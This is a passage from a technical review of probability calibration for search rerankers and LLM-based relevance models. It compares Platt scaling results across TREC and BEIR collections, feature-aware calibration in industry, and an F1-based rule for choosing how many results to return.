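Like any increasing correction, Platt scaling affects only the reliability term of the Brier score. It lowered MiniLM's Brier score by 0.288, so miscalibration made up more than half of the native score. The correction also narrowed the gap between the best and worst rankers from 0.284 to 0.049.

Little of that remaining gap comes from the scale of the probabilities. After correction, MiniLM's Brier score was still 0.041 worse than Jev's, but their ECEs were close, at 0.108 and 0.100. If every pair's predicted probability differed from the observed rate of relevance by the model's ECE, the reliability terms would be 0.012 and 0.010, a difference of 0.002. Most of the rest must come from resolution, which is consistent with Jev's much higher AUC. MonoT5-3B is an exception, since by the same estimate its higher ECE explains nearly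 half of its deficit against Jev. Its corrected Brier score was also worse than that of bge-reranker-v2-m3, although its AUC was better.

The order of the best rankers is less certain than it looks in the table. Jev and pplx-decider did not differ significantly after correction. Jev beat bge-reranker-v2-m3 by 0.030 in Brier score on DL21, but by only 0.005 on DL20, which was not significant. Clef-Flash scored about the same as Jev on DL20 (0.119 against 0.123) but much worse on the new collection. Zhuang and colleagues also added bge-reranker-v2-m3 and monoT5-3B after seeing the first DL21 results, though they fitted the corrections with the same code.

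Platt scaling also removed most of the effect of the question's wording. Replacing the assessors' question with a simple two-level one raised Jev's native Brier score on DL21 from 0.213 to 0.322. After a separate correction for each question, the scores were 0.147 and 0.156, respectively. Six other wordings gave native scores from 0.196 to 0.308, but after correction none was more than 0.006 worse than the assessors' question. The wording therefore mainly shifts and stretches Jev's probabilities. A developer who changes the question has to fit the correction again.

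### The same correction on other collections

Zhuang and colleagues next applied the DL19 corrections to four BEIR collections without refitting them. They did not run the two open decision models on these collections. The table gives averages over the four collections.

| Ranker | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.227 → 0.181 | 0.241 → 0.217 | 1.251 → 0.685 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.186 → 0.191 | 0.215 → 0.216 | 0.938 → 0.703 |
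| monoT5-3B | 0.177 → 0.095 | 0.204 → 0.175 | 0.902 → 0.552 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.124 → 0.179 | 0.177 → 0.199 | 0.578 → 0.611 |
| Jev | 0.175 → 0.206 | 0.197 → 0.214 | 1.044 → 0.654 |

Jev's log loss improved on every collection, but its average Brier score got worse. This can happen because log loss penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose the correction raises the probability of one relevant document from 0.000001 to 0.05 and lowers that of ten other relevant documents from 0.70 to 0.40. The first change reduces the total log loss by 10.8, more than the 5.6 that the other ten add. But it reduces the total squared error by only 0.1, while the other ten add 2.7.

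The correction worsened Jev's Brier score on TREC-COVID and DBPedia-Entity, improved it on TREC-NEWS and barely changed it on Robust04. On TREC-COVID, the correction harmed every ranker except monoT5-3B, the only one whose Brier score improved on all four collections. FLAN-UL2's native probabilities were already moderate, and its Brier score got worse on all four.

A change in the definition of relevance probably contributed. The BEIR test counted grade 1 and above as relevant, while the DL19 fit required grade 2. The question put to the models also excluded texts that were merely related. Under the looser definition, more documents count as relevant at any given score, so a downward correction that was right for TREC can go too far. The base rates and types of text also changed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

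### Why two studies disagree about Jev

Zhuang and colleagues measured a native ECE for Jev of 0.198 on DL20 and 0.211 on DL21. Dinzinger and colleagues measured much lower values, 0.075 when Jev read all the candidates together and 0.125 when it read one passage at a time. Both studies used judged BM25 candidates and counted grades 2 and 3 as relevant.

The mode explains part of the difference. Zhuang and colleagues had Jev read passages one at a time, so 0.125 is the fairer comparison.

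The test years also differ, because Dinzinger and colleagues averaged over DL19 to DL23, but this alone cannot explain the figure of 0.075. Five years averaging 0.075 would have a total ECE of 0.375, which is less than the total of 0.409 that Zhuang and colleagues found for DL20 and DL21 alone. An average of 0.125 would be possible only if the other three years averaged about 0.072.

Both studies also tested two cross-encoders, which need no question. These provide a rough check on the effect of the years.

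| Ranker | Zhuang and colleagues, mean of DL20 and DL21 | Dinzinger and colleagues, mean of DL19 to DL23, one passage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.252 | 0.231 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.303 | 0.312 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.208 | 0.144 |
| Jev | 0.205 | 0.125 |

The cross-encoders' results agree to within about 0.02, but the two decision models' results differ by 0.06 and 0.08. The years therefore seem to matter little on average, and the most likely cause of the remaining difference is the question. Dinzinger and colleagues asked whether the passage answers the query, yes or no, while Zhuang and colleagues asked for one of four grades. Wording can have an effect this large, since changing to the looser question in Dinzinger and colleagues' own tests raised Jev's ECE from 0.125 to 0.260 with one passage at a time.

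Some doubt remains, because two of Zhuang and colleagues' alternative wordings were direct yes/no questions, and even these gave native Brier scores of at least 0.196 on DL21. Jev averaged 0.127 in Dinzinger and colleagues' joint mode. Running one study's question on the other's pairs, year by year, would resolve this doubt.

### Platt scaling fitted on MS MARCO

Dinzinger and colleagues also corrected their rerankers, but fitted the corrections on 1,000 MS MARCO development queries instead of TREC judgments. The table gives the results on DL19 to DL23. F1 is calculated for the set of passages with a probability of at least 0.5.

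| Reranker | ECE, native | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | F1, native | F1, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 0.511 | 0.326 | 0.226 | 0.318 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.257 | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.463 | 0.074 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.312 | 0.257 | 0.232 | 0.420 | 0.058 |
| Prism-4B | 0.218 | 0.202 | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.057 |
| Their own reranker (9B) | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.231 | 0.466 | 0.069 |

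After Platt scaling, no reranker had an F1 above 0.081, because hardly any passage still scored 0.5 or higher. MS MARCO has about one passage marked relevant per query, so the correction estimates how often a passage with a given score had been marked relevant, not how often it is relevant. TREC queries have many more relevant passages.

The ECE values confirm that the corrected probabilities were close to zero. About a quarter of the judged TREC passages are relevant, so a ranker that gave every passage a probability of 0 would have an ECE of about 0.25. After Platt scaling, all the rerankers in the table have an ECE between 0.226 and 0.238, which suggests an average prediction of 0.01 or 0.02. For monoT5-3B, ECE improved even though the filter became almost useless.

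The ranking was unaffected, and a much lower threshold would have recovered the lost F1. Adjusting the intercept for the base rate is another possible fix. If 1% of the MS MARCO candidates were marked relevant and 25% of the TREC passages are relevant, the base-rate formula adds 3.5 to every logit, and a corrected probability of 0.05 becomes 0.64. This adjustment assumes the two sets differ only in their base rates, but annotators may have been more likely to mark some kinds of relevant passage than others, which would also distort the slope.

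Recommender systems have a similar problem, since a user may have ignored an item only because it was never on the screen. Kweon corrects for this during fitting. If ω is the chance that the user saw the item, and y is 1 for a click or purchase and 0 otherwise, the loss is

−(y/ω) ln p − (1 − y/ω) ln(1 − p)

On average, this equals the log loss for the user's real preferences. With ω = 0.25, an observed positive counts as four positives and minus three negatives, which makes up for the three other positives that the data miss. Kweon estimates ω from each item's popularity. A developer using MS MARCO would need the probability that a relevant passage was marked as relevant, but no published record gives this for individual passages. The 43 judged queries of DL19 were therefore more useful for fitting than 1,000 queries with sparse labels.

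### Corrections that use more than the score

Platt scaling and isotonic regression assign the same probability to all pairs with the same score. Companies with large click logs can instead fit corrections that also depend on the item, the user or the page.

Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *LiRank*, describe a layer that LinkedIn trains together with its ranking networks. It cuts the range of logits into steps and gives each step its own slope:

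corrected logit = b + Σ max(0, w_i + e_i) v_i

Here v_i is the part of step i that lies below the document's logit, w_i is a learned weight, and e_i is an adjustment computed from features. With steps of width 1 and slopes of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a logit of 2.5 becomes 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1, or 1.4, plus b. No slope can be negative, so if the features stay the same, the corrected logit never falls as the original rises. In a test on advertising clicks, adding the layer to a model with identifiers for ads, campaigns and advertisers raised its AUC gain over the baseline from 1.27% to 1.39%.

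For job search, Borisyuk and colleagues fit a similar layer after training. It predicts the chance of a click at each of 25 positions in the list, and the AUC for clicks rose from 0.670 to 0.710. People click more on results near the top, so knowing the position makes clicks easier to predict. The AUC can therefore rise without the layer being any better at recognising suitable jobs.

At the video platform Kuaishou, Bai and colleagues replaced the steps with a small neural network. The network outputs a positive slope for every combination of score and features. Adding up these slopes gives a curve that always rises with the score when the features are fixed. The table compares this method with simpler corrections on Avazu, a dataset of advertising clicks. The last column shows the average relative error in the number of clicks predicted for each website.

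| Correction | AUC | ECE | Error by website |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7413 | 0.0413 | 0.421 |
| Platt scaling | 0.7413 | 0.0109 | 0.229 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.7413 | 0.0088 | 0.231 |
| Network with features | 0.7521 | 0.0033 | 0.117 |

Platt scaling removed about three-quarters of the expected calibration error (ECE) but less than half of the error measured separately for each website. Much of the remaining error was positive on some sites and negative on others, so it cancelled out in the ECE. The network could correct each site separately, which also improved the ranking. Without the features, its AUC fell back to 0.7413.

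In a week-long test on Kuaishou's video search, the network increased total watch time by 0.41% compared with a smoothed form of isotonic regression. The search engine combines several predictions, such as the chances of a click and of a long view, into one ranking score, so correcting them can change the final order even when each correction preserves the order of its own scores.

A correction that can improve the ranking can also make it worse. Suppose a developer estimates the offset for forum posts from 20 judged pairs, 30% of them relevant. The standard error of the estimated log odds is about 0.5, which is larger than the difference in log odds between documents with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50. An estimation error could therefore place a forum post above an article that is more likely to be relevant. Bai and colleagues had 8.1 million examples for fitting on Avazu, but DL19 has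 only 2,257 pairs from 43 queries, too few to fit many separate corrections.

Clicks are also a different target from relevance. A correction fitted to them reproduces the effects of position and of attractive titles.

### Choosing where to cut the list

With better probabilities, a system can decide how many documents to return for each query. *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation* (2024) does this for recommendations by fitting a correction for each user and picking the list length with the highest expected benefit. A search engine has no judgments for a new query, so Zhuang and colleagues used one correction for all queries.

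Their rule, introduced earlier, picks the list length k with the highest estimated F1. By definition, F1 = 2TP / (k + R), where TP is the number of returned documents that are relevant and R is the number of relevant candidates. With S as the sum of the probabilities of the returned documents and R̂ as the sum over all candidates, the estimate is

F = 2S / (k + R̂)

Returning one more document, with probability p, increases the estimate if

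2(S + p) / (k + 1 + R̂) > 2S / (k + R̂)

Multiplying out and cancelling gives p > S / (k + R̂), or p > F / 2. The system should therefore keep adding documents while the next one's probability is more than half the current F. In the four-document example, F is 0.594 after the first document. The second document's probability is 0.30, just above half of that, so the system returns it. F is then 0.596, and the third document's probability of 0.10 is less than half of that, so the system stops.

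The threshold varies with the query. If the top documents are almost certainly relevant and account for most of the relevant candidates, F is close to 1 and the threshold is near 0.5. If all the candidates are doubtful, F is low, so the threshold is lower and the system accepts documents that are less likely to be relevant.

On DL21, Zhuang and colleagues compared the rule with fixed list lengths and with a single probability threshold tuned on DL19. They removed unjudged passages before cutting the lists. The "best possible" column shows the F1 from using the human labels to choose each query's cut-off.

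| Ranker | First 10 | First 20 | Rule, native | Rule, corrected | Tuned threshold | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.476 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.733 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.443 | 0.511 | 0.549 | 0.566 | 0.557 | 0.743 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.451 | 0.506 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.566 | 0.741 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.439 | 0.503 | 0.548 | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.725 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.464 | 0.519 | 0.556 | 0.593 | 0.576 | 0.744 |
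| Jev | 0.506 | 0.544 | 0.618 | 0.638 | 0.630 | 0.778 |
| pplx-decider | 0.503 | 0.552 | 0.614 | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.790 |

For Jev, the rule reached 0.638 with corrected probabilities, compared with 0.506 for always returning ten passages. Most of that gain came from adapting the list length to the query, since the rule already reached 0.618 with native probabilities. The correction added 0.020 and shortened the average list from 28.6 to 26.1 passages, because probabilities that are too high make the rule return too many. Ten is also low for DL21, and always returning twenty did better than ten for every ranker.

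The tuned threshold performed almost as well as the rule and did better for MiniLM and monoT5-3B. For corrected Jev, the threshold was 0.30, close to half of its F1, as the derivation predicts. The developer has to collect judgments either way, because the correction needs them too. The rule's advantage is that the same corrected probabilities can serve other purposes, such as setting a cut-off when missing a relevant document is worse than returning an irrelevant one.

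The choice of ranker affected F1 more than the correction did. With corrected probabilities, pplx-decider's F1 was 0.141 higher than MiniLM's, while the correction added at most 0.044 for any ranker. Even pplx-decider's F1 was 0.132 below its best possible value, partly because the best cut-off depends on which individual passages turn out to be relevant, information that isn't available when the cut-off is chosen.

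The rule also cannot return an empty list. F is zero before the first document is added, so any document with a probability above zero increases it. A system that has to recognise questions without an answer needs a separate minimum probability. DL21 cannot be used to test this minimum, because the track kept only queries with relevant passages.
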